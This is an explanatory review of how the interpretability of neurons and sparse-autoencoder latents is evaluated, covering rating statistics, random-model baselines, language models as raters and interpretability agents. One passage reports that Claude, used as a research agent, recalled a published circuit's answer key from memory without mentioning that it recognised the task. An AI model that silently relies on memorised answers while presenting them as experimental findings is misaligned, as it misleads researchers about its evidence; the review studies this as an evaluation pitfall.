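Every score rose when SigLIP supplied the prior, and the score of Linear Explanations for ViT-B-16 more than doubled. SigLIP may have corrected the workers' mistakes, or its estimates may have overridden their answers. For example, if SigLIP gives an image a 0.1% chance of containing the concept and three workers all answer "present", the calculated chance rises to only about 4%.

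A SigLIP prior may favor Linear Explanations, which also uses SigLIP to find its explanations. The method used a larger version than the prior, but the two versions may well make similar mistakes. Suppose SigLIP tends to detect goats on any rocky slope, and a neuron responds to rocky slopes. Linear Explanations might then choose "goat", and the prior would support that choice even where workers saw no goat. The automated evaluation that picked the five methods used the same large version of SigLIP as Linear Explanations, so the method also had an advantage there.

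The team's test of its procedure is a good reason to use the prior. The test covered ten neurons, with 600 images each, nine raters per image, and ImageNet's labels as the correct answers. SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per explanation without SigLIP, more than the 540 in the main study. But the concepts were ImageNet categories that the team chose because they were relatively clear. Some explanations in the main study were much vaguer, such as "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", and SigLIP's accuracy on animals and objects is weak evidence of how well it judges those.

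The workers probably found them harder too. Their κ fell from 0.395 in the test to 0.274 for ResNet-50 and 0.191 for ViT-B-16. Rarer concepts could explain part of the fall, since κ drops when nearly every answer is the same, but the true error rate may also have been above 23%. Three of the authors reached 0.774 on the test neurons, so careful raters can do much better.

Repeating the analysis with SigLIP 2 as the prior gave similar results, but this is a weak check because SigLIP 2 is a newer model from the same family. A more reassuring experiment involved no human ratings and no prior. The team used the explanations to find neurons that could recognise categories from other image collections. Linear Explanations did best on all three sets of categories, though on one of them it scored 0.727 and CLIP-Dissect scored 0.726. Linear Explanations is probably the best of the five methods, but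 the people-only columns are a safer guide to the size of its lead.

### How many components

Even perfect raters leave sampling error, because another random sample of components would give a different percentage. The study of Softmax Linear Units (SoLU) rated 60 neurons from each 64-layer model and found 42% interpretable with the new design and 33% without it. For a difference between two separate samples, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as

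SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

where the standard error of each share *s* is √(s(1 − s)/n). That gives √(0.42 × 0.58/60 + 0.33 × 0.67/60), or 8.8 percentage points. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, so it runs from about −8 to +26 points.

The interval for the 64-layer model includes both zero and the 25-point gain found in the smaller models. The smaller-model gain combines results from four model sizes, with 240 neurons per design, and has an interval of about 16 to 34 points. The gap between the two gains is 16 points, with an interval of about −3 to +35. Because that interval includes zero, the benefit may not have shrunk at 64 layers, and the suggested explanations may be unnecessary.

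The study would have needed about 450 neurons per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 9 points at the usual 5% significance level. With 60 per model, the chance was about 17%.

### More answers or more components

Collecting several ratings of each neuron would not have solved this problem. Miller, who writes about test questions for language models, separates two sources of error. In a rating study with *n* components and *K* ratings of each, they are

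variance of the average = (V + E/K) / n

*V* is the variation between components, and *E* is the average variation between ratings of the same component. More ratings reduce only *E*, while more components reduce both. In Miller's example, the probability of a "yes" is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, so *V* is 1/12 and *E* is 1/6. Applied to components, this gives:

| Components | Ratings of each | Total ratings | Standard error |
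| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 6.5 points |
| 60 | 6 | 360 | 4.3 points |
| 60 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 3.7 points |
| 360 | 1 | 360 | 2.6 points |

Rating 360 components once each gives a more precise result than rating the same 60 any number of times. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) similarly found that, for the same budget, rating each document once gave consistently more stable results than rating half as many documents twice.

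Repeated ratings are more valuable when the goal is to label a particular image or latent correctly. The Mechanical Turk study used three raters per image because a single "present" rating for a rare concept is weak evidence that the concept is there. Even in that study, fewer raters per image and more images worked better when the budget was smaller.

### Many ratings from few people

The table assumes that all the ratings are independent, which is rarely true if the same person gives many of them. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this:

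SE²_clustered = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum runs over all pairs of different answers from the same group, here the same rater. A strict rater's answers are mostly below the average *s̄*, so the products of their differences from *s̄* are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller groups test questions about the same passage. On one reading test, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

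In the SoLU study, there was a gap of about 20 points between the strictest rater and the other two on ordinary neurons, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.05 between answers from the same rater. Even this small correlation increases the variance by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × 0.05 if each rater gives *m* answers. If five raters judge 40 latents each, the factor is 2.95, and their 200 ratings are equivalent to about 68 independent ones. The same number of ratings would be equivalent to about 174 if fifty raters judged four latents each.

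*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that studies need a larger budget to reach significance when the analysis tracks each rater's behaviour across items. The best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another.

A comparison between two methods suffers less if every rater judges both, as in the study of Gated SAEs. Testing both methods on the same components also helps, since some components are hard to explain by any method. If *r* is the correlation between the two methods' scores, then

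SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

The p-values in *Beyond Top Activations* come from a test that does not account for such pairing, although the five methods presumably explained the same 100 neurons in each model. For ResNet-50 with human raters only, Linear Explanations leads CLIP-Dissect by 0.024, with a margin of error of about 0.028. If the two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.5, a paired test would reduce the margin to about 0.020, and the lead would be significant without SigLIP. For ViT-B-16, the lead is only 0.008, which would not be significant even in a paired test.

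## Comparing ratings with random baselines

Even a precise estimate that 75% of latents are interpretable means little until we know what percentage the same protocol would yield when there is nothing to find. Researchers measure this by replacing part of the study with something random and repeating the ratings.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, is an influential early example. A saliency map highlights the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier's decision, and researchers often judged such maps by eye. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the maps. For some methods the maps changed, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation still outlined the object after the higher layers were randomized, although the network could no longer classify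 anything. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which requires no training, so a sensible-looking map was not evidence of what the classifier had learned.

### Four baselines

Likewise, if ratings of components stay as high after researchers randomise part of the process, that part was not the reason for the high ratings.

| Baseline | What is random | What stays the same | Question |
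| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random examples | The texts or images | Raters and instructions | Do raters see patterns in anything? |
| Random directions | The component | The trained model and the search for top examples | Are these components easier to interpret than arbitrary ones? |
| Random model | The model's weights | The data, the architecture and the SAE's training | Do the ratings depend on what the model learned? |
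| Partly random dictionary | Some of the SAE's weights | The trained model and the rest of the SAE's training | Do the ratings depend on what that part of the SAE learned? |

A component can beat one baseline but not another. BERT's neurons did far better than random sentences but no better than random directions. Much like random examples, the trials with uninformative references in the two-image test showed how often participants succeed without learning anything about the component.

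Some random baselines are too easy to beat. *SAE-Audit* (2026) compares SAE latents with neurons and random directions in a language model. A random direction is as likely to point towards the model's activations as away from them, so roughly half of these directions are active on any given token. Raters would struggle to describe something that is active on half of all text, so latents could get higher ratings just because they are active less often. A fairer baseline would give each random direction a threshold so that it is active as rarely as a typical latent.

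Constant activity can also raise a score. When *SAE-Audit* tested components on passages written for a different component's label, neurons and random directions still reached 36–66% accuracy, compared with 2–4% for SAE latents. A component that is active on almost any text will pass a test like this even with the wrong label.

### Shuffled weights in *Towards Monosemanticity*

Bricken and colleagues tested whether their latents reflected the model or only patterns in its training text. They randomly shuffled the entries within each of the model's weight matrices and trained a new SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the new SAE's latents were active on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. Others were active on seemingly arbitrary pieces of LaTeX or code, and they could not find interpretations of these that made much sense. They concluded that training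 gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

This was an informal inspection, and the paper does not mention blinding. People who expect nonsense from a shuffled model may give up on interpreting its latents sooner. The team published the latents and invited readers to inspect them.

In an appendix, the trained model scored higher than the shuffled model on the 14-point rubric. Part of that advantage comes from the item on output tokens, where the shuffled model's latents scored zero. A latent that is active only on "span" could still get full marks for confidence (3), activating tokens (5) and specificity (3), for a total of 11, well above the 8 that the team considered quite interpretable. The paper does not say whether the rater was blinded for this comparison. Blinding might not have worked anyway, because meaningless output tokens would have revealed which model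 was shuffled.

In the automated scoring, however, the shuffled model's latents had the higher median score. The language model Claude wrote an explanation of each latent and used it to predict activations on new text. More of the shuffled model's latents were active on only a single token, even at their weakest activations, which made them trivial to predict. Among the remaining latents, the trained model's scored higher, and the shuffled model's scored about as badly as polysemantic neurons.

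The two models differed more clearly in how their latents affected the output. Claude also judged which tokens each latent should make more likely, a task where guessing would give 50% accuracy. Its median accuracy was 74% for the trained model's latents and 50% for the shuffled model's. An SAE isn't trained on these effects, so Bricken and colleagues argue that if the effects make sense, that must be a property of the model.

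### Trained and random Pythia models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on up to five versions of each model. The versions differ in their weights or in their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input.

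| Version | What the team changed |
| --- | --- |
| Trained | Nothing |
| Step 0 | Used the model's weights from before training |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Drew new weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Did the same but kept the trained embeddings |
| Noise control | Kept the trained weights but replaced the embeddings with fresh random numbers at every token |

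In the noise control, a word such as "cat" gets different numbers each time it appears, so no latent can respond to it consistently. The team expected scores in this control to be no better than chance.

The team used a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, instead of human raters to score these latents. They drew 100 latents at random from each SAE, and Llama wrote an explanation of each. Llama then saw passages with some tokens highlighted and judged, from the explanation, whether those tokens activate the latent. The score is the chance that Llama ranks a correctly highlighted example above an incorrectly highlighted one, so guessing gives 0.5.

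In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. Random versions scored relatively worse in the smallest models. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text produced a similar pattern.

Bricken and colleagues' automated scores distinguished trained from random models only among latents that respond to more than one token. Over all latents, the random model had the higher median score. Heap and colleagues write, without this restriction, that the scores distinguished the models, but the two studies agree more closely than that suggests.

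Llama's scores also varied little with the quality of the SAE. On the one-billion-parameter model, a much smaller SAE with only four active latents per token was clearly worse at reconstructing the activations but got similar scores. According to a second-hand report in a comment on the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, other interpretability researchers accepted the result but thought the scoring method partly explained it. If they are right, the result is weaker evidence against SAEs but still just as strong a reason to doubt the scores.

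The versions did differ in how many distinct tokens a latent responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation, over its top examples, that falls on token *t*. The entropy H is zero if all the activation is on one token and grows as it spreads over more. Entropy was generally lower in the random models. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models but not in the random ones. When a latent in a random model responded to many tokens, Llama usually explained it poorly. The trained model also had latents that responded to many tokens and still had good explanations, and these are the best candidates for something the model learned.

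The paper's examples suggest how people might have rated the same latents. Each of the nine shown from random versions of the largest model has a single word or fragment highlighted in its three top passages, such as "Stark", "Christian", "tasks" or "Fest". Llama described the "Stark" latent as nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something, but a person would immediately notice the repeated word. One of the three latents shown from the trained model is active on "in JDK", an unreadable symbol and parts of a file path, and most people would probably reject it. A dozen latents are too few to be conclusive, but human raters with a tick box might well prefer the random model.

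### How a random network keeps structure

Heap and colleagues give a simple reason why random models have readable latents. Suppose the input *x* is a mixture of a few concepts from a long list:

x = Dz + noise

where *z* says how strongly each concept is present (mostly zero) and the columns of *D* are the concepts' directions. A layer that multiplies *x* by random weights *W* gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

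After a random layer, the same few concepts are present, each with a new direction, and an SAE may still be able to find those directions. The random layer only preserves the readable structure, which comes from the text.

Real layers also contain the function σ, so the team tested small random networks that include it. Even pure noise became easier to describe with a few latents after passing through these networks. Random networks may therefore create some sparsity as well as preserve it, and the team leaves open which effect matters more in Pythia. However, sparsity can't fully explain high scores. The noise control has trained weights, but its latents were almost impossible to explain once tokens no longer had consistent embeddings.

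The "Stark" latent seems to respond to "Stark", and an engineer could use it to find that word. It would be a false positive for the claim that the model had learned something about Stark, because the model's weights had never been trained.

How much structure a random network can preserve depends on the subject. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess by Karvonen and colleagues, in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, may not correspond to sparse structure in the input the way words do. A random model is therefore a much tougher baseline for a latent that responds to a word than for one that responds to a knight fork.

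### Partly random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. They first tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions. When the directions varied realistically in how often they appeared, three of four types of SAE accounted for about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the directions, mostly the most common ones. The fourth type recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong directions. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that when SAEs were trained with limited computing power, reconstruction seemed to have converged, but the directions found in different runs were hardly more alike than those of random dictionaries.

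For real activations, the team used three baselines. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each latent adds to the reconstruction. In the first baseline, the decoder is random and frozen. In the second, the decoder can change during training, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the third, the encoder's directions are random and frozen, but its thresholds can change.

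These are the results for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| Dictionary | Variation explained | Probing | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how accurately a single latent identifies a concept such as sentiment, and guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

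The interpretability test had GPT-4o-mini describe 200 latents from each dictionary and then use the descriptions to distinguish 50 activating texts from 50 random ones. The average score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the SAE with a decoder near its random initialization. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

According to the abstract, the baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The 0.69 and 0.73 come from different baselines, and no single baseline does that well on everything. Across two models and three layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of variation explained, 21 of 30 for probing, and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs per dictionary, real differences could easily have gone undetected in the remaining comparisons.

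The editing test also has a high floor. Its score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. One frozen dictionary for Llama 3 8B explained none of the variation and probed at chance, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The test therefore barely separates a working dictionary from a useless one on that model. It separates them better on layer 12 of Gemma, where the frozen decoder's 0.55 is much closer to the 0.5 expected from doing nothing than to the trained SAE's 0.72.

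For ratings of activating examples, it matters most which half of the SAE is random. Raters see when a latent is active, and the encoder determines that. Two of the three baselines leave the encoder free to learn, so the score of 0.88 does not show that random latents are interpretable. The decoder in that baseline is not very random either. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

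d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where *r* is the random start and *u* is any direction at right angles to it, which training can choose. The similarity between two random directions in this space is typically about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves plenty of room to learn. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a decoder direction has practically no chance of matching a given true feature under this constraint. That is correct for a close match, but a partial match may be enough to do well on these tests. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered the editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68, which supports the team's view that the scores need little learning, while freezing the decoder completely lowered it to about 0.55.

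The frozen encoder is the baseline most relevant to what raters judge, and it scored much lower on interpretability. Training the encoder to determine when latents are active therefore seems to make them easier to explain. But 30% of a dictionary with 73,728 latents is still about 22,000, which is more than enough to supply a paper with convincing examples.

The first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, from February 2026, concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The revised version concludes that current metrics cannot show that SAEs have learned meaningful features, and states that this is not a verdict against SAEs. Heap and colleagues similarly changed the title of their preprint from *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* to one about the metrics. The narrower conclusion fits the evidence better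 in both cases.

### Which claims survive a high baseline

Suppose raters accept 80% of latents from a trained model and 80% from a random one. They still recognized patterns in 80% of the trained model's latents, and if those patterns hold on new text, claims of prediction are still supported. But an accepted latent is no longer evidence that the model learned anything, since raters were just as likely to accept one from a model that had learned nothing. Claims that the model uses a latent require interventions regardless of the ratings, and Bricken and colleagues' results for output tokens show that such evidence can distinguish trained from random models when ratings of activations do not.

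When the two percentages differ, subtracting one from the other can mislead. Imagine 100 latents from each model:

| Latents that raters accept | Trained model | Random model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Respond to a single token | 20 | 70 |
| Respond to a broader concept | 60 | 0 |
| Total | 80 | 70 |

Sixty of the trained model's latents are of a kind that the random model lacks entirely, so the ten-point difference understates the effect of training. Reporting the two kinds of latents separately, as Bricken and colleagues did for their automated scores, avoids this problem.

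Researchers can use human labels to distinguish trained SAEs from untrained ones in vision models. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) started with images in which people had already labelled attributes, such as a bird's striped belly. For each attribute, they looked for a small group of latents active on the same images. Because larger dictionaries offer more candidates and so match better by chance, they subtracted the score of an untrained SAE. They then checked whether those latents switched on or off between two images that differed only in that attribute. Of the measures tested, only these two reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. The labellers never judged a latent, so they could not favour one. The vision models were trained in every case, so the result is about what the SAE learned,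 not what the vision model learned.

Of these studies, only Bricken and colleagues' had a person score latents from both a trained and a random language model, and that person may have been able to tell which model each latent came from. A blinded repeat would need to hide the output tokens or have them rated separately, and to report results for single-token latents on their own. It would show whether people, unlike Llama, rate latents higher when they reflect something the model has learned.

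## Language models as raters, and people as the check on them

Large studies often use a language model as the rater, as Heap and colleagues did, because people are slow. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research lab Transluce, one author described 100 neurons by hand, taking about 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that rate, describing all 458,752 neurons in the language model Llama 3.1 8B would take about 27,500 hours, or 14 years of full-time work. The study's automated system described them all for about $21,000.

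Costs have also fallen quickly. The research group EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 latents with Llama 3.1 would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

### How a language model explains a component and scores the explanation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the basic method at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They ran GPT-2 XL on a large set of texts and kept those that activated a neuron most. GPT-4 read these texts as a list of tokens, each followed by the neuron's activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and wrote a short explanation. A second copy of GPT-4, called the simulator, then saw the explanation and some text without the activations, and predicted an activation for every token. Its prediction is an average of the numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability it gives each one:

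predicted activation = Σ k × P(k)

The simulation score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. Correlation ignores scale, so predictions of 0, 1 and 4 get a perfect score when the real activations are 0, 2 and 8.

Bills and colleagues also put the predicted activations back into GPT-2 XL in place of the real ones. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of lecture notes, give the formula for this ablation score:

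1 − (change in output with predicted activations) / (change in output with the neuron's average activation)

The score is 1 if the replacement changes nothing and 0 if the predictions work no better than a constant. Wrong predictions lower the score only when they affect what the model writes next. Calculating it takes a lot of compute, so the team mostly reported the correlation.

Paulo and colleagues use two cheaper scores, detection and fuzzing.

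| Score | What the language model sees with the explanation | What it must answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | A passage | How active the component is on each token |
| Detection | Several passages | Which passages activate the component |
| Fuzzing | Passages with some tokens highlighted | Whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate it |

Detection doesn't test whether an explanation identifies the right words. If a latent is active on quantities in recipes, "recipes" and "quantities in recipes" could get the same detection score, because both match the same passages. The second explanation would score higher on fuzzing if some of the wrong highlights fell on other words in the recipes.

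### The original comparison with people

Bills and colleagues had contractors write their own explanations and evaluate GPT-4's. According to OpenAI's summary, GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's. Most of GPT-4's explanations scored poorly, and just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about 0.3%) had an explanation that scored at least 0.8.

A good explanation can score low because the simulator uses it poorly. Atkinson and Feucht note that GPT-4 was also worse than people at simulating neurons, so it may have failed to use some good explanations. In Choi and colleagues' results, the same automated descriptions averaged 0.61 with a simulator trained for the task and 0.38 with a larger model given only instructions. A simulation score of 0.4 is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which simulator produced it.

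Bills and colleagues also worried about the opposite error, that an explanation might help GPT-4 predict activations through a private code that makes no sense to people. They found that people preferred the higher-scoring explanations, which is decent evidence against a private code. But preference doesn't show that an explanation is accurate, and many of the highest-scoring explanations later did badly in the tests by Huang and colleagues.

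### How 97.3% agreement can go with a correlation of 0.74

Researchers who use an automated rater now often compare its answers with those of a few people. In the intruder study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for latents correlated at about 0.85 with human scores but were lower overall. Claude could therefore rank latents much as people do, but it would undercount the latents above a fixed pass mark.

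In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score SAE latents by detection. To check its scores, they recruited three annotators from their university to repeat the whole process for 30 latents. For each latent, the annotators read 15 activating passages, wrote an explanation, and predicted which of 15 new passages would activate it. Each annotator made 450 predictions.

The three annotators made the same prediction as GPT-5-mini 97.3% of the time on average, and their agreement rates differed by only about one percentage point. The scores that latents got from the annotators and from GPT-5-mini matched less closely, with correlations that averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 across annotators.

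The 97.3% agreement is well above chance. In the paper's sample prompt, the explanation is about round or circular shapes, and 6 of the 15 passages (40%) contain "round" or "circular". If raters picked 40% of passages without reading them, they would agree 52% of the time, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.94.

The correlation is lower because it compares scores for whole latents, and those scores hardly vary. The SAEs in the check averaged about 0.92, so there were probably few bad latents to tell apart from the good ones. An agreement rate of 97.3% leaves 12 disagreements out of 450. Suppose they fall on 12 different latents, and half of them raise the annotator's score for the latent by one passage in 15 while the other half lower it. If both sets of scores have a standard deviation of *s*, then

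r = 1 − [12/30 × (1/15)²] / (2s²)

The correlation is 0.74 with a standard deviation of 0.058, less than one passage in 15. With the same 12 disagreements, it would be 0.98 if the standard deviation were 0.2.

The two figures matter for different uses of the scores. The agreement rate suggests that GPT-5-mini and these annotators would report nearly the same average for a dictionary. The correlation of 0.74 is a reason not to use the scores to pick the best latents from a dictionary where nearly all of them do well. It is also imprecise, because with 30 latents it is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.87.

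### How far a small check carries

The agreement may be this high because the task is easy. In the sample prompt, the other nine passages are about things like stock trading and Facebook, and nobody would expect them to activate a latent for round shapes. The only hard case is a passage about the eleventh round of a racing series. With more passages like that one, people and GPT-5-mini might disagree much more often.

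All 30 latents came from layer 12 of one model, Gemma 2 2B, and from two types of SAE. Jin and colleagues also trained SAEs at layer 20 and on two models with about eight billion parameters. The check gives little information about the latents from those SAEs, which could be more abstract and harder for GPT-5-mini to judge.

Scoring by a language model can't show which of two methods is better when the difference between them is small. In Jin and colleagues' test, GPT-5-mini gave their new type of SAE an average score of 0.924 and the standard type 0.921, a difference of between one and two predictions in 450. They claim only that their method does not significantly affect interpretability, which fits the data. They repeated the scoring with GPT-5, whose scores for latents correlated with GPT-5-mini's at 0.81 to 0.94. The result therefore doesn't depend on one particular judge, but two models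 from the same company may well make the same mistakes.

*ALMANACS* (2023) studied a related task, testing whether explanations of a model's decisions help GPT-4 predict that model's behaviour. It compared GPT-4 with ten people who each worked for 40 hours. GPT-4 predicted better than the people on almost every task, but for hiring decisions, two kinds of explanation helped the people and did not help GPT-4. The study concludes that its automated test is more likely to miss a real benefit than to report a false one, and that the test should supplement human evaluation rather than replace it.

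A rater that is better at guessing may need explanations less, so it can be a worse judge of whether they are useful to people. The same could happen with latents. If a language model can tell from the passages alone which ones belong together, even a vague explanation will get a good detection score.

A human check on an automated rater is most convincing when it covers the cases where the automated ratings will affect the study's conclusion. For a study that compares two layers, this means having people rate latents from both, because an automated rater that rates one layer's latents slightly too low can make the layers appear to differ when they don't.

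### When automated descriptions outscore a person's

The Transluce study found the opposite of the 2023 result. For 100 random neurons, automated descriptions had an average simulation score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for those written by a human expert. The automated description scored higher for 75 of the neurons, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The comparison was fair in some respects. Four experts first described a few neurons, and the team chose the one whose scores were consistently higher. That expert, who was also an author, saw the same texts as the automated system and could test descriptions on the simulator and revise them. The expert and the system each selected their best description using one set of texts, and those descriptions were scored on another set.

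But the automated system had 25 attempts per neuron, while the expert made about three. Extra attempts can raise the best score considerably. For a neuron that responds to word fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and "CAB", five automated descriptions scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86, an average of only 0.25. Scoring the best of three automated descriptions would have shown how much of the system's advantage comes from better writing and how much from more attempts.

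Choi and colleagues had also trained the system on descriptions that this simulator scored highly, and had trained the simulator on descriptions from a similar system, which gave the automated descriptions an advantage. Recognising this, they rescored everything with a simulator that had no such training. The automated descriptions' lead shrank from 0.06 to 0.04 (p = 0.02), and they scored higher for 65 of 100 neurons. The shared training therefore explains part of the lead, but probably not all of it.

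Even if the automated descriptions clearly outscored the expert's, that would show only that they better help a language model predict activations, mostly on the texts where a neuron is most active. For one neuron, the automated description was "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning", with three examples, and scored 0.83. The expert's description was "Terms related to reinforcement learning", with seven examples, and scored 0.74. Most readers would learn the same thing from either. Choi and colleagues also warn that a trained simulator could pick up patterns that people can't interpret, and so favour descriptions that are less clear to people.

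The result supports using automated descriptions to search hundreds of thousands of neurons, since they seem about as good as what an expert writes in a few minutes. But it doesn't show that they are better than what an expert could write after a day of experimenting with one neuron.

Language model judges can favour descriptions written by language models, and asking people to choose between descriptions avoids this bias. Atkinson and Feucht describe such a test of MAIA, a system that designs its own experiments on vision models. The test used artificial neurons with known functions, and human judges slightly preferred MAIA's explanations to those written by people.

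Explanations are likely to become more tailored to the judge as systems revise them automatically. *NeuronScope* (2026), for example, splits an explanation into separate meanings and rewrites each one in response to the neuron's activations. This should make explanations more precise, but a high score on the measure used to guide the revisions is weaker evidence for an explanation than the same score on a measure that wasn't used.

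### Published explanations as the answer key

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, examined a more ambitious use of language models, an agent that works out what each part of a circuit does. A circuit is a set of attention heads and neuron layers that together perform one task, and researchers usually need many experiments to explain its parts. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, could inspect where a head attends, convert a component's output into predicted tokens, and replace that output with the component's output on a different prompt. After each round of experiments, it proposed several hypotheses and designed new tests, using an average of 4.5 rounds per component.

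The answer key came from six published circuit analyses, in which human researchers had sorted components into groups and described what each group does. GPT-5 read each of the agent's explanations and picked the published description that matched it best. An explanation counted as correct if GPT-5 picked the description of the component's group.

These accuracies need a different baseline for each task, because some of the published groups are very large. The last column below shows this baseline, which is the accuracy of an agent that gives every component the description of the largest group.

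| Task | Model | Components | Groups | Always naming the largest group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who receives an object | GPT-2 Small | 18 | 6 | 22% |
| Who receives an object | Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 | 29% |
| Which years come later | GPT-2 Small | 12 | 2 | 67% |
| Completing an acronym | GPT-2 Small | 8 | 3 | 50% |
| The colour of an object | GPT-2 Medium | 27 | 3 | 41% |
| What a box contains | Llama 7B | 64 | 4 | 63% |

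The agent did fairly well but rarely matched the experts perfectly. A simpler system, in which Claude read a fixed set of results once and ran no experiments of its own, did about as well. When Haklay and colleagues examined the disagreements, they found that the experts were sometimes wrong.

One published analysis calls head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When the team tested the head on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. That is much more than chance for all but very short texts, so the label has some basis. It may also fit better on the prompts that the original researchers used. But predictions based on the label would be wrong for most ordinary texts.

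The labels for the box task have a similar problem. The original researchers described 40 heads as fetching the correct object, such as the apple when the prompt asks what is in the apple's box. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 prompts. Individual heads attended most to the correct object on 2% to 90% of the prompts, and 28 of them did so on fewer than half. For five heads, the output pointed most strongly to a wrong object on more than half of the prompts. The 40 heads may still fetch the correct object as a group, but an agent that describes one of them differently may be more accurate than the original label.

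The other problem is that the agent might have memorized the answer key. GPT-2 Small's circuit for working out who receives an object, in prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", is one of the best known in the field. When the team asked Claude about this circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the heads and their roles from memory. The reply printed in the paper puts 16 of the 18 heads in the right groups and adds two wrong entries. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorized parts of the circuit.

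This would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned during its analysis that it recognised the task, it mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and its answers contained mistakes. On the box task, Claude said it didn't know the published findings but still guessed a broadly similar mechanism. The few circuits that researchers have studied well tend to involve similar steps, so a model can guess well without running an experiment.

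To find out whether the agent used its evidence at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed each experimental result with a shuffled copy:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy hardly changed at low values of α and fell sharply above 0.7, so memory alone cannot explain the agent's success. The steady accuracy before that drop is harder to interpret, because at α = 0.7 an attention weight of 0.8 on the right name shrinks to 0.24, while the shuffled copy can put 0.56 on a random token. The agent might have identified the right name because it kept reappearing across prompts while the random peaks moved, or it might have filled the gaps from memory.

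Comparing final answers also leaves out the quality of the research behind them. The agent tested whether a head still worked with other verbs, or with companies instead of people, and the simpler system could not run such tests. If both reach the same description, they get the same score, even though the agent has better evidence for it.

### A test that needs no expert explanations

Haklay and colleagues propose checking the groups against the model itself. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. The team swapped the weights that decide where a head attends (KQ) and, separately, those that decide what it passes on (OV). The distance between two heads is the average effect of the two swaps:

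distance = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much the next-token probabilities change. The silhouette score, a standard measure of clustering, then compares each head's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. It ranges from −1 to 1, and higher scores mean that heads in a group are more interchangeable.

| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups, average |
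| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who receives an object, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
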